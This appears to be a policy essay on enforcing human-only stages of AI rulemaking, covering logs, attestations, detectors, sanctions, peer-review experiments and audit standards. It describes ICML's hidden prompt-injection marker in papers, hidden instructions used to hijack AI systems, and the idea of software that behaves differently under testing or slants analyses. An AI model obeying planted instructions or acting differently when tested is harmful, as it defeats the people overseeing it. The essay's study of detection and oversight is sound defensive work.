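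Suppliers can also make an AI tool refuse certain requests. Copilot in the US House of Representatives refuses to criticise parties, politicians or political groups, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A ministry could ask for a similar block on questions about its AI rule and leave the tool on for other work. But an analyst could get much of the same help by asking about a similar topic, such as incident reporting in aviation. The ministry would also be relying on an AI company to design the block, even though its purpose is to guard against such companies.

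### Separate machines and rooms

A stricter authority could give analysts a computer with no internet connection and only the software that the stage requires, such as a plain text editor and a spreadsheet without AI functions. If analysts also leave their phones outside the room, they can't easily consult a chatbot while they work. The computer also can't update automatically, so updates won't restore AI features that were turned off.

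The room controls only what the analyst does inside it. On the train there, she could ask a chatbot for the five best objections to incident reporting and remember them when she arrives. She could also bring in paper copies of sources shaped by AI.

The bigger drawback is that most analysis requires research. The impact assessment in the earlier budget included 60 hours of searches and 180 hours of summarising sources, and both would be difficult without a connection. The 80 hours (about 11 working days) for choosing options and effects to count would suit an offline room much better, because that work is mostly thinking, arguing and writing short lists. Two or three analysts should share the room, because an analyst working alone has no colleagues to challenge her.

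If the analysts need a document, they could send a written request to a librarian outside, who would retrieve it on a connected computer. Later reviewers could see from her list of requests what the analysts had looked for. This arrangement is slow and would be excessive for a routine rule, but the burden is small for a stage that lasts two weeks.

### Access logs

An access log records which websites or programs someone used and when. On an official network, the log can show that an analyst opened a chatbot's website six times on the day she finished her assessment. If the authority runs its own AI tool, the log may also contain her questions and the answers. These would be much better evidence, because they could show whether she asked for a translation or a conclusion.

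Logs show little about the use of embedded features. An analyst who read a generated answer and one who scrolled past it would both appear as visitors to the same search page. Some visits to a chatbot's website are also innocent, for example when an analyst of AI rules reads its terms of use. And a log of the official network doesn't cover a personal phone on a mobile connection, a home computer, or a model that runs on the analyst's own machine.

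Staff can easily move work outside official systems. The House of Representatives had cleared several chatbots for official use and bought 6,000 Copilot licences, but one Republican aide still exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts to a personal Claude account, where the chatbot built a database of his dealings with reporters. He told the Post that he didn't know all the rules. He was not analysing legislation, but another aide could have used a personal account to do so, and the House's logs would probably not have recorded it.

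Approved tools can still make logs more useful. Analysts who may use an official chatbot for their other work have less reason to open a personal account, so more of their AI use is recorded in a log that the authority controls. The European Commission has such a tool, GPT@EC, which the European Ombudsman's office is also testing. The office investigates the Commission, and it has an agreement that stops Commission staff from seeing its drafts and case material without permission. An authority that borrows another body's tool needs a similar agreement about the logs, which can reveal the authority's doubts about a rule before it has published anything.

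Reading everyone's logs all the time would be intrusive, and most of the suspicious activity it turned up would have an innocent explanation. Keeping the logs from the reserved stage and letting a named investigator open them only for a specific reason would be more proportionate.

### Attestations and working notes

An attestation costs almost nothing and can correct ignorance, which seems to be common. Most of the congressional staff the Post interviewed said they didn't know the rules on AI. One former senior House staffer recalled, "We just had a free-for-all." An analyst who has to sign a list of prohibited uses before she starts will at least know what they are. If she signs again at the end, she can't easily claim that she misunderstood.

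But a signature is reliable only if the person is honest and remembers correctly. The 506 reviewers whom ICML caught using an LLM had explicitly agreed not to use one. An honest analyst may also sign a false statement because she has forgotten reading a generated answer in March.

It would be harder for the analyst to sign the statement carelessly if she had to attach the record of accidental exposures that the model clause requires, rather than just declare that she used no AI. If the record is empty after months of web searches, a reviewer can ask whether she kept it properly.

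Working notes can support the statement by showing how a conclusion developed. They include the first list of options, calculations, interview records, and the version history that many word processors save automatically. If an analyst favours a public register in her first four drafts and rejects it in the fifth with 800 finished words, a reviewer can ask what happened in between. She may have a good answer, such as an interview that changed her mind or text pasted from her own notebook.

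An analyst who wants to deceive can have an LLM write the notes too, including abandoned ideas. Version history is harder to fake, since she would have to retype the LLM's text over days, with plausible corrections, which takes so long that she might as well do the work herself. Staff who expect a court or a journalist to read their notes may also stop writing down their doubts.

A dispute over EU research funding shows why an authority should make such records during the work. In October 2025, a company complained to the Ombudsman that outside experts had used third-party AI systems when assessing its application, making the evaluation unfair. European Ombudsman's *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)* (2026) reports that she found the agency's account of this evaluation clear and reasonable, and did not investigate it. She did open an inquiry into the rules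 on evaluators' use of AI and the agency's openness about it. European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) says that on 30 October 2026 she asked the Commission to strengthen accountability and transparency in this area. A company that dislikes an AI rule could similarly suspect that AI did the analysis behind it, and without records made at the time, a ministry could offer only its staff's word in reply.

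### Spot checks and accidental traces

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, has introduced unannounced spot checks in her office. Her staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work, but not to generate final products such as speeches, and they may not upload personal information about constituents. Her policy is much looser than a reserved stage, but the same kind of check would work for both. An inspector could check which AI features are active on an analyst's laptop, or pick a paragraph and ask to see the notes behind it.

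Spot checks are more likely to catch someone who breaks the rule often. Suppose an office checks a random tenth of its memos, and a check always detects AI use. The office then has a 10% chance of catching an analyst who used AI for one memo and a 65% chance of catching one who used it for ten (1 − 0.9^10). If a check detects only half of the breaches, the chance for ten memos drops to 40%. If a reserved stage produces just one long document, the inspector should sample conclusions within it instead. Tracing five conclusions through the notes to their sources would show fairly well whether the analyst had done the work.

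Some AI use can be detected without an inspection, because people leave traces of it by mistake. In summer 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of the amendment's summary contained a time-stamp and the words "Claude responded:". A staff member had copied the chatbot's answer without cleaning it up. He had broken no rule, and Luna said that most staff used AI.

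The European Commission answered a request for documents with a link marked as coming from ChatGPT. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in November 2025. Its researcher Kris Shrishak argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in public documents and name the tool, even if staff have checked the output. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission replied that it had its own GPT tool and clear internal guidelines, and that "there is always human oversight".

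The Ombudsman appears to have published no outcome for the complaint about the link. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three inquiries into AI in the EU administration that were open in spring 2026, on AI standards, the experts who evaluate funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice. The complaint is not among them, so it is unclear whether the Ombudsman rejected it, settled it informally or has yet to decide.

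A marked link is weak evidence of how someone prepared a document. An official may have asked ChatGPT to write the whole reply, used it to find one web page, or copied the link from a colleague's email. The link justifies asking the official how the document was prepared, but little more. Whether there is a mark to find also depends on the tool. The European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* cover third-party tools on the public internet and leave internal ones to a separate assessment, and text from an internal tool might carry no mark. An authority should still search finished documents for chatbot names, marked links and stray time-stamps, since software can do this in seconds, but the search will catch only careless users.

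### ICML's hidden marker

To detect LLM-written reviews, the ICML organisers added an instruction to the PDF of each submitted paper that a person reading the page would not see but an LLM processing the file would. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in any review the LLM wrote. If a reviewer uploaded the paper, asked for a review and pasted in the answer, the phrases would appear in the submitted review.

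The organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would almost never write both by coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews under the ban at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

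The method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

The true number of violations must be higher. News of the marker was public for almost the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could remove it or delete the phrases. LLMs also did not always follow the hidden instruction, though most did so more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. If the rate was exactly 80% and nobody edited the output, 795 detected cases would imply about 990 reviews pasted from an LLM. That estimate would still leave out reviewers who rewrote the LLM's answer, typed in questions without uploading the file, or asked only for a list of weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only some of the most egregious and careless uses.

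ICML reports that the 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews. That total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs, but the organisers took action only over reviews under the ban, so detected violations made up a larger share of those. The share would be about 2% if half of all reviews were under the ban, and about 4% if a quarter were. Agarwal and colleagues do not give the actual split.

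A ministry's analysts might cheat less than peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid and work to tight deadlines. The analysts might also cheat more, if their employer imposed the restriction on them and nobody was looking for hidden phrases. The ICML case doesn't show which is more likely, but it shows that a clear promise is not enough to prevent cheating, even among volunteers who accepted the ban.

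A ministry could copy the method by marking the working copies of public comments it gives its analysts. It should leave the official record unmarked and keep marked files away from colleagues who may use AI, because the hidden phrases could contaminate their work. A screen reader might also read the hidden text aloud to a blind analyst. Attackers use hidden instructions to hijack AI systems, so the marker will become less effective if developers teach models to ignore such instructions.

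### AI-text detectors

ICML chose not to use general AI-text detectors. The main problem with these detectors is that much of the work they flag can be honest, even when they seem accurate.

Suppose a ministry tests 1,000 memos with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If analysts used AI to write 50 of the memos, the detector flags, on average, 45 of those and 9.5 of the 950 human ones, so about 17% of its flags are wrong. If they used AI to write only 10 of the memos, it flags 9 of those and 9.9 of the 990 human ones, so about half of its flags are wrong.

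In general, if *p* is the share of memos written with AI, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human memos that it wrongly flags, the share of wrong flags is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*).

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate *f*, and 1% may be optimistic for some methods. The table uses the original 1%, the 2.4% rate of Suvanto and colleagues' paragraph test, and a much better 0.1%. All rows assume the detector catches 90% of AI-written memos.

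| Memos written with AI | Human memos wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 45 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 5% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 45 | 22.8 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 9 | 23.8 | 73% |

As compliance improves, honest people make up a larger share of the analysts the detector flags. Each analyst's risk of a false flag also grows with every memo. An analyst who writes 50 memos a year without AI has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag at a 1% false-positive rate, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because the detector may keep flagging someone whose natural style resembles an LLM's and never flag her colleagues.

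Detectors are also more likely to raise a false alarm on a long document. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written paragraph in a thousand, a human-written assessment with 200 paragraphs has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. A ministry could ignore single flags and act only when many paragraphs are flagged, but it would then miss an analyst who used an LLM for just the paragraph that compares the options.

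The 90% figure is also too high for people who try to hide their AI use, since rewriting an LLM's text can remove the patterns that detectors rely on. Even a perfect detector would miss AI use that leaves no text behind. An analyst may ask an LLM for the main arguments against incident reporting, or read its summary of a 60-page comment, and then write every sentence herself. The detector would correctly classify her text as human-written, even though the LLM selected her arguments.

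The ERC lets reviewers use AI to polish and translate their reviews under certain conditions, so a detector might flag a reviewer who had broken no rule. The model clause avoids this problem by also prohibiting rephrasing, but a detector would still mostly find the less serious breaches.

A flag can therefore justify a closer look at the writer's notes, but not punishment. If the ministry uses a detector at all, it should first test it on several hundred of its own memos written before ChatGPT, to measure how often the detector flags human work in the office's style.

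### Questioning the analyst

An experienced colleague can learn a good deal about whether an analyst did her own work by asking her to explain it without notes. He might ask which option she nearly recommended, where her estimate of reporting hours came from, and what finding would have changed her mind. An analyst who spent weeks comparing the options can usually answer and say where she is unsure, while one who pasted an LLM's answer may know the conclusion but not the alternatives.

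The ERC bans AI summaries because a reviewer's core task is to understand the whole proposal. Oral questioning tests that understanding directly, which no log or detector can do. It can also reveal AI help with ideas, at least when the analyst accepted the ideas without thinking them through.

Questioning analysts about their work will miss one who studied the LLM's reasoning carefully and adopted it as her own. It can also be unfair to an analyst who is nervous, speaks in a second language or finished the work four months ago. The questioner should ask about substance and let the analyst check her notes for figures after she has tried to answer without them.

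Questioning analysts is most useful in combination with other evidence. In the case where analysts used AI for 1% of the memos, the detector correctly flagged nine memos and wrongly flagged about ten. Suppose that 60% of the flagged analysts who used AI fail the questioning, but only 5% of those who didn't. On average, 5.4 analysts who used AI and 0.5 who didn't would fail, so about 92% of those who failed would have used AI. The two failure rates are invented, and 40% of the flagged analysts who used AI would still pass. But even a modest second test can turn a weak flag into fairly strong evidence if the two tests go wrong for different reasons.

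### Sanctions

Guidance in the House of Representatives forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions with AI or use it to finalise legislation. In theory, staff who break the rules could lose access to AI tools, be suspended or dismissed, and even face a fine or prison. But nobody the Post asked knew of a case in which the House or the Senate had formally disciplined anyone for breaking its AI rules.

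Such a case may still exist. The Post spoke to more than two dozen members and staff, and a spokesperson for the House's chief administrative officer declined to discuss possible enforcement. Informal discipline does happen. One press secretary found her assistant using AI against office policy and had what she called "a very robust conversation" with her staff. Still, the House has little chance of finding violations, because it relies mostly on staff to report their colleagues or themselves.

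The ban on AI finalising legislation would be hard to enforce even with better detection, because it still allows AI to help write a bill. A staff member who reads an LLM's draft and changes one comma could say that a person finalised it, and investigators would struggle to prove otherwise. A ban on any AI use during a defined stage would at least let them look for a specific fact, which is whether anyone used AI during that stage.

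To enforce its ban, ICML deleted all 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because the marker appeared in more than half of the reviews they submitted. Some reviewers served in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, from 398 of these reviewers who had broken the ban. The other 108 reviewers who broke it had no active paper that depended on their reviewing. Some reviewers later wrote to the organisers to admit breaking it.

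The penalties also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Papers in this field often have several authors, so some authors probably lost a submission because of a co-author's conduct. The organisers warned that some papers would need new reviewers, and that reviewers whose papers they had rejected might stop responding. ICML could defend these harsh measures because its evidence was strong. A ministry that imposed similar penalties based on a detector's flag would soon punish an innocent analyst.

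A ministry should respond to a proven breach first by repairing the analysis. Another person repeats the affected part without AI, and the authority publishes a note if the original has already influenced a decision. Penalties for the analyst can then depend on whether she concealed the breach. An analyst who reports an accidental exposure, as the model clause requires, should face none. Deliberate concealment after a signed attestation is more serious, and the authority can treat it like any other false statement by an official.

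If a check finds that AI contributed to the comparison of options, the team that wrote it loses weeks of work and misses its deadline, so the team's own manager has good reason not to look too closely. In the US Congress, hundreds of individual offices largely police themselves. A stage reserved for humans needs a checker from outside the team, such as an internal auditor or an official from another ministry, with the right to see notes and logs.

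### What enforcement would cost

The table shows the estimated work of enforcing a restriction on the human-only impact assessment for the incident rule. The assessment took 950 hours, or about 128 working days at 7.4 hours a day. All the figures are illustrative.

| Control | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off features | 6 tests after updates, 2 hours each | 12 |
| Attestation | Signing at the start and end, with a list of accidental exposures | 1 |
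| Working notes | 10 minutes a day for 128 days | 21 |
| Log review | One check for a specific reason | 4 |
| Spot checks | 5 conclusions traced through the notes, 3 hours each | 15 |
| Oral questioning | 2 questioners and the analyst for 2 hours, plus 4 hours of preparation per questioner | 14 |
| **Total** | | **67** |

Enforcement would add about 7% to the assessment, or £4,800 at the specialist's rate. In the earlier budget, avoiding AI took between 107 and 288 extra hours. Enforcement would raise that range to 174 to 355 hours, or about £13,000 to £26,000. An authority with several assessments under way could share the tests run after updates among them, which might slightly lower the figure for each.

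A ministry with three officials could drop the technical tests, the log review and the spot checks, and keep the attestation, the notes and the questioning, which together would take 36 hours. The ministry would lose most of its protection against embedded features, so its analysts would have to switch those off themselves and record any that came back on. The notes and questioning would be worth much of the time they take even without a restriction, because they also expose weak reasoning that didn't involve AI.

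## Testing whether a partial restriction protects or only reassures

An analyst can obey the restriction completely and still help produce a slanted rule, because her colleagues used AI at the stages before and after hers. The protection from a partial restriction therefore depends on whether people at the reserved stages notice slants introduced at other stages. If they rarely do, the restriction may mainly make the rule look more trustworthy than it is.

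### A chain or a check

In the incident example, the regulator reserved defining the problem, comparing options and making the final decision for people, and allowed AI at the other stages. People at each stage may build on whatever they receive from the one before, so reserving a stage would stop AI from adding a slant there but would not remove one it had introduced earlier. For example, an evidence file full of studies of voluntary reporting will probably lead to a voluntary scheme, even if people compare the options and make the decision.

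Reserving only one stage of the analysis for people may achieve little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an LLM has a 7% chance of introducing a serious slant at each of four stages, independently. The chance that it introduces at least one is then 1 − 0.93^4, or about 25%. If people take over one stage, that chance falls to 1 − 0.93^3, or about 20%.

A reserved stage can also work as an independent check, where people catch some of the slants in the material they receive. If a slant enters at the open stages with probability *p*, and people at the reserved stage catch a share *c* of slants, the probability that one remains is

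*p*(1 − *c*).

If *p* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.5, the probability of an uncaught slant is 0.10. If the analysts rely on an AI summary instead of reading the evidence, they may catch only a tenth of the slants, which would raise that probability to 0.18. These figures are also illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *c*.

| Use of AI | Chance that a slant remains |
|---|---|
| AI at all four stages | 25% |
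| One stage reserved, catching nothing | 20% |
| One stage reserved, catching a tenth | 18% |
| One stage reserved, catching half | 10% |

The last two rows can describe the same restriction, with the same signed attestations. Colleagues at the open evidence stage could write the summary with AI and give it to analysts who never use a chatbot. The model clause forbids using an LLM's output to summarise material for a reserved stage, but the authority would have to state explicitly that this includes summaries from colleagues.

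A check can also catch only the slants that enter before it. The people comparing options can catch a slant in the evidence, but not one that enters later, in the impact assessment or the draft. If half of the 20% risk arises after the reserved stage, catching half of the earlier slants leaves a risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, instead of the 10% that would remain if all of it arose earlier. Defining the problem comes first, so the people doing it have almost nothing to check. The minister comes last and could in principle catch everything, but a minister with an hour and a briefing note will catch very little. To catch the later slants, the regulator could have the people who compared the options read the finished rule before the minister sees it.

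*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in AI systems, makes a similar distinction between a person who forms part of a decision process and one who oversees it and can correct it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which seems to call for a person as one of the steps. The AI Act instead requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and the taxonomy suggests that this may protect people better if it works well. Having people present at a reserved stage is likewise not enough to make the restriction protective.

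### What a working check needs

The relay objection applies to analysts at the reserved stage if all their inputs come through the same AI, so they should be able to open the original documents and run some searches of their own. A reviewer can then count how many of the sources behind their conclusions came from outside the material the AI supplied.

Analysts also need time to use those inputs. The 80 hours budgeted earlier for choosing options and effects did not include reading the sources. With only those hours, analysts will rely on summaries, whatever the rule requires. Reading the 20 most important sources themselves, at three hours each, would add 60 hours, so a reserved stage that works as a check takes about 140 hours.

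Catching a slant doesn't help if others can overrule the analysts, as DOGE's staff overruled the acting chairman's objections to some of the grant cancellations. The analysts should be able to send an evidence file back, and the timetable should leave time for somebody to redo it. If a senior official overrules them, a written reason would at least show later readers what they disagreed about.

Finally, the analysts must be able to do the work unaided, and even experts can be poor at catching errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which the organisers inserted a flaw into a submission. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it, while GPT-4, now an old model, could find certain flaws. Peer reviewers have less time than a ministry's analysts, and a technical flaw differs from a missing policy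 option. Still, a catch rate of one half has not been measured and is an optimistic assumption.

### A standard from voting security

Election experts have dealt with a similar problem. Many American voting machines used to record votes only in software, so a bug or an attack could change the result without leaving a trace. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The US guidelines for voting systems have included this principle since 2021.

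A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them meets the standard. If the scanner miscounts, officials can find out by counting the ballots by hand. The hand count also supplies the right result without a new election, which makes the system strongly software-independent. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". This avoids having to prove the software correct, which he considers effectively impossible for complex programs.

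Rivest suggests a thought experiment that also works for rulemaking. He asks whether an adversary who could secretly replace any of the software could then change the result without fear of detection. In the incident example, the regulator's LLM builds the evidence file, sorts the comments and drafts the text, and the adversary would replace it with one that favours AI developers. If the rule could then come out weaker and nobody could ever tell why, the process depends on the software.

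The regulator can pass this test for work that has a right answer. It could keep every comment and have a person sort a random sample by hand. If the LLM had misfiled 2% of 10,000 comments, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and reading the sample would take 25 hours. One misfiled comment would justify a larger sample, though it would not prove a slant. The regulator could also repeat the main cost calculations from the original data.

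Judgements are harder to check, because no recount can establish how much an early warning is worth. Rivest leaves out a related case, in which a touch screen could sway voters by showing one candidate's name slightly brighter. Software independence does not cover this, because there is no correct result until the voter has chosen. An LLM that describes one option more warmly than the others does much the same thing. Taken literally, the standard therefore misses the kind of slant that a reserved stage is mainly meant to prevent.

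A sequence rule brings the regulator closer to the standard for elections. Under this rule, an analyst files a dated note before she sees any AI output. Like a marked ballot, the note records a human judgement that later AI output cannot alter. A suitable standard for AI rules might be that an unnoticed slant in the AI cannot change the options, estimates or recommendation without leaving a difference that a reviewer could find. To meet it, the regulator would need the original documents, the dated notes, a reviewer who compares them with the finished assessment, and the power to redo a stage. This standard is weaker than the one for elections because AI-shaped sources could still influence the note.

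Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) formalized the idea mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence* and found gaps in it. A system is software-independent only with respect to a particular set of audits, which must be legal and affordable. If a developer refuses to show the records behind a cost estimate, auditors cannot tell whether an LLM exaggerated it. A system that rejected every result would also meet the original definition, because the definition sets no penalty for false alarms. A regulator that blamed AI for every difference between a note and the finished assessment would likewise discard good corrections.

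The standard also explains why testing an LLM before buying it is not enough. Some election officials cast test votes on voting machines to see whether they count correctly. Rivest objects that malicious software might be able to tell a test from a real election. A ministry's bias tests have the same weakness. Rivest also doubts that running machines from several vendors side by side would solve the problem.

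### Human oversight as false comfort

Rules that require a person to check a machine have a poor record. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and compared the oversight they require with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide that oversight. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because officials feel safe adopting an algorithm once a person is supervising it. They also let the agency and the vendor blame the supervisor when something goes wrong.

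This criticism applies only partly to a reserved stage. Green's evidence concerns people who oversee an algorithm's output, whereas the analyst at a reserved stage does the work herself. Automation bias cannot affect her in the same way if she never sees an AI's answer. But when she receives an evidence file that an LLM built, she is in practice overseeing the LLM, and Green's evidence applies to her too.

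His point about legitimacy applies fully here. A ministry could reserve one stage for humans, announce that people had done the analysis, and use AI for everything else with less opposition than before. If the rule later turned out to favour AI companies, the ministry could blame the analysts who had signed the attestation.

Several replies accept much of Green's evidence but not his pessimism. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the worry that oversight only legitimises imperfect systems, and in response sets out what would make oversight effective. The overseer must be morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions, and her success depends on the design of the system, her own abilities and her working conditions. An authority can improve all three, so on this view bad oversight is a reason to fix the arrangements.

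Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers are unreliable and may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. He would design oversight as democracies design government, with limits and checks, because officials cannot be assumed to always behave well. For a stage reserved for humans, this would mean having a second person who can challenge the analyst and publishing reasons that outsiders can dispute.

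These replies show that human oversight could work, but not that governments usually meet the conditions for it. Green's own alternative would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the case. An agency could still commission a flattering study, and public review is slow. But this burden of proof suits a human-only restriction, because an authority that wants credit for protecting its analysis should have to show that the protection works.

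### Signs of false assurance

An authority, or a sceptical outsider, can look for several warning signs:

- **Work has moved to open stages.** The evidence file arrives with a ranking of the options and a recommended choice, and the people comparing options finish in a day what the budget gave them weeks to do.
- **The label has no audit behind it.** The published assessment says that people did the analysis, but nobody outside the team has looked at the notes.
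- **Checking has weakened elsewhere.** Other ministries send fewer objections, or the authority cuts its checks on AI at the open stages because the important part is "human-only".
- **Nothing ever goes back.** The reserved stage has never returned an evidence file or changed a recommendation.

In peer review, a rule on LLM use at one stage can leave an important later stage open. In 2026, ICML gave no specific guidance on LLMs to area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 75 of 160 area chairs had used an LLM for this work. Of the 72 who described how, 46% had used it to combine the views in different reviews. Even if a reviewer obeys the full ban, the area chair might use an LLM to help weigh her review. This doesn't show that anyone moved work to the later stage to escape the ban.

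An audit of the label has to test whether human oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the analyst had signed the attestation, attended the training and switched off the AI features, even if the analyst caught only a tenth of the slants. Jamroga and colleagues similarly distinguish a voting system that people can verify from an election that somebody has verified. Notes make the analysis verifiable, but it remains unverified if nobody reads them.

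The loss of outside scrutiny can cancel a weak restriction's benefit. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. Suppose other ministries, campaigners and courts normally catch 40% of the slants that reach them. With AI at all four stages, they reduce the risk from 25% to 15%. With a reserved stage that catches a tenth of slants, the risk that one reaches these outsiders is 18%. If hearing that a human was involved reassured them so much that they caught only 10%, the remaining risk would be about 16%, slightly worse than with no restriction. If the reserved stage caught half, the risk would be 10% even if the outsiders stopped checking altogether.

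That example holds only if scrutiny falls a lot, and nobody has measured whether a human-only label reduces it at all. A lack of rejections is also weak evidence, at first, that the check isn't working. If 20% of rules have a slant and the reserved stage catches half of them, it would send work back for about one rule in ten. It would have a 35% chance of finding nothing in ten rules, but only a 4% chance of finding nothing in 30. Most regulators will write fewer than 30 AI rules, so they need a quicker way to learn whether the check works.

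### Two experiments in peer review

Before its 2026 reviews began, ICML announced that it might randomly assign some reviewers to the full ban or the policy allowing limited LLM use. It wanted to detect and correct any systematic difference in scores and learn which policy worked better. Kim and colleagues published the results in September 2026.

Authors had agreed to either policy, allowing or banning LLMs in reviewing, for 16,877 papers. ICML randomly assigned a tenth of these papers to reviewers under the ban. It accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and the reviewers' confidence was also nearly identical. Reviews were about 7% longer where ICML allowed LLMs, and area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

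The organisers also randomised 1,920 reviewers and compared their reviews of the same papers. For the 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the average difference in scores was 0.002. The group that could use LLMs again wrote slightly longer reviews, but this time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

The ban therefore seems to have done little harm to quality at ICML and to have changed few decisions. But the experiment compared two policies, not work with and without AI, and many reviewers ignored the ban. In samples from the randomised groups, the detector Pangram classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the other policy. If the ban changed how only 13% of reviewers worked, its effect on those reviewers could be about eight times the average. The average difference in scores could plausibly be as large as 0.07, so LLM use might have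 moved a score by more than half a point. In the survey, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of the others said they had used an LLM. That gap of 69 percentage points would limit the effect on a score to about a tenth of a point.

The averages could also miss a bias, because the mean score might not change if LLMs made reviewers kinder to one type of paper and harsher to another. LLM makers had no particular stake in the verdict on most of the papers, but they do have one in AI rules. A ministry can use ICML's method, but it can't infer from ICML's results that a ban makes no difference.

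NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, designed its 2026 experiment differently. It randomly assigns each paper that a participating reviewer handles to one of three conditions: no assistance, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with more structured guidance. The same person can thus work under several conditions, which separates the effect of the LLM from differences between reviewers. The area chairs who judge the reviews don't know which condition applied. The conference logs reviewers' full exchanges with its LLM, but the logs would not reveal a reviewer who secretly used her own chatbot. NeurIPS appears to have published no results yet.

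Any such experiment should also measure what people lose by working without AI. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of articles with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The earlier comparisons they cite had mixed results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. An authority that excludes AI may therefore be giving up quality to gain independence, although a better review can still be slanted.

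### A pilot for AI rules

A regulator could measure the catch rate directly by planting slants in evidence files and seeing who finds them. It should use past or invented rules, so that no planted slant can reach a real one. The pilot could work like this:

1. An outside team prepares evidence files on several AI rules. In four-fifths of the files it plants one slant, for instance by removing the best studies of mandatory reporting or inflating a cost. Half of the slants favour AI developers and half go against them.
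2. Twenty-five analysts each compare the options for three rules, spending two days on each.
3. Every analyst works once without AI from the original documents, once without AI but with an AI-written summary of the file, and once with AI and careful checking. The team decides at random which rule goes with which condition, and in what order.
4. The analysts list anything that seems missing, exaggerated or one-sided, and recommend an option.
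5. Experts who don't know the conditions judge the results.

At 15 hours per exercise, the analysts' time comes to 1,125 hours, or £81,000 at the specialist's rate. That is somewhat more than one human-only impact assessment costs, so several authorities should share the expense. The exercises are short enough to hold in an offline room without phones, which would avoid the problem ICML had with reviewers ignoring its ban.

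The pilot would yield 20 planted slants in each condition, which by a standard calculation gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 10%. Distinguishing 50% from 40% would take nearly 400 slants in each condition. The pilot can therefore show whether a reserved stage is closer to a chain or a check, but it cannot rank two fairly good methods.

A separate trial could test whether the human-only label reassures people too much. Reviewers from other ministries and outside groups would read the same slanted assessment, but half of the copies, chosen at random, would carry the label. With about 80 reviewers for each version, the trial would probably detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of reviewers who notice the slant.

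The regulator should then try parallel analysis on a real rule. Two teams would compare the options without AI and two with it, and none would see another's work before finishing. Each kind needs two teams because people disagree even when they work the same way. If the teams with AI differ from the teams without it no more than the teams without it differ from each other, the comparison shows no sign of slant. At 140 hours per team, the test would take up to 560 hours and cost about £40,000. A consistent lean across several rules would be strong evidence of slant, but a difference on one rule would not.

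The regulator should publish what it will measure, and what each result would mean, before the test starts. Otherwise, an authority that has already promised a human-only analysis could choose whichever measure made the promise look wise.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Result that would count against the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Slants caught | Share of planted slants that analysts report or correct | People without AI catch no more than people with AI and checks |
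| False alarms | Complaints that blind experts judge unfounded | People without AI raise many more of them |
| Direction of errors | Missed slants for and against AI developers, counted separately | People without AI miss more slants that favour developers |
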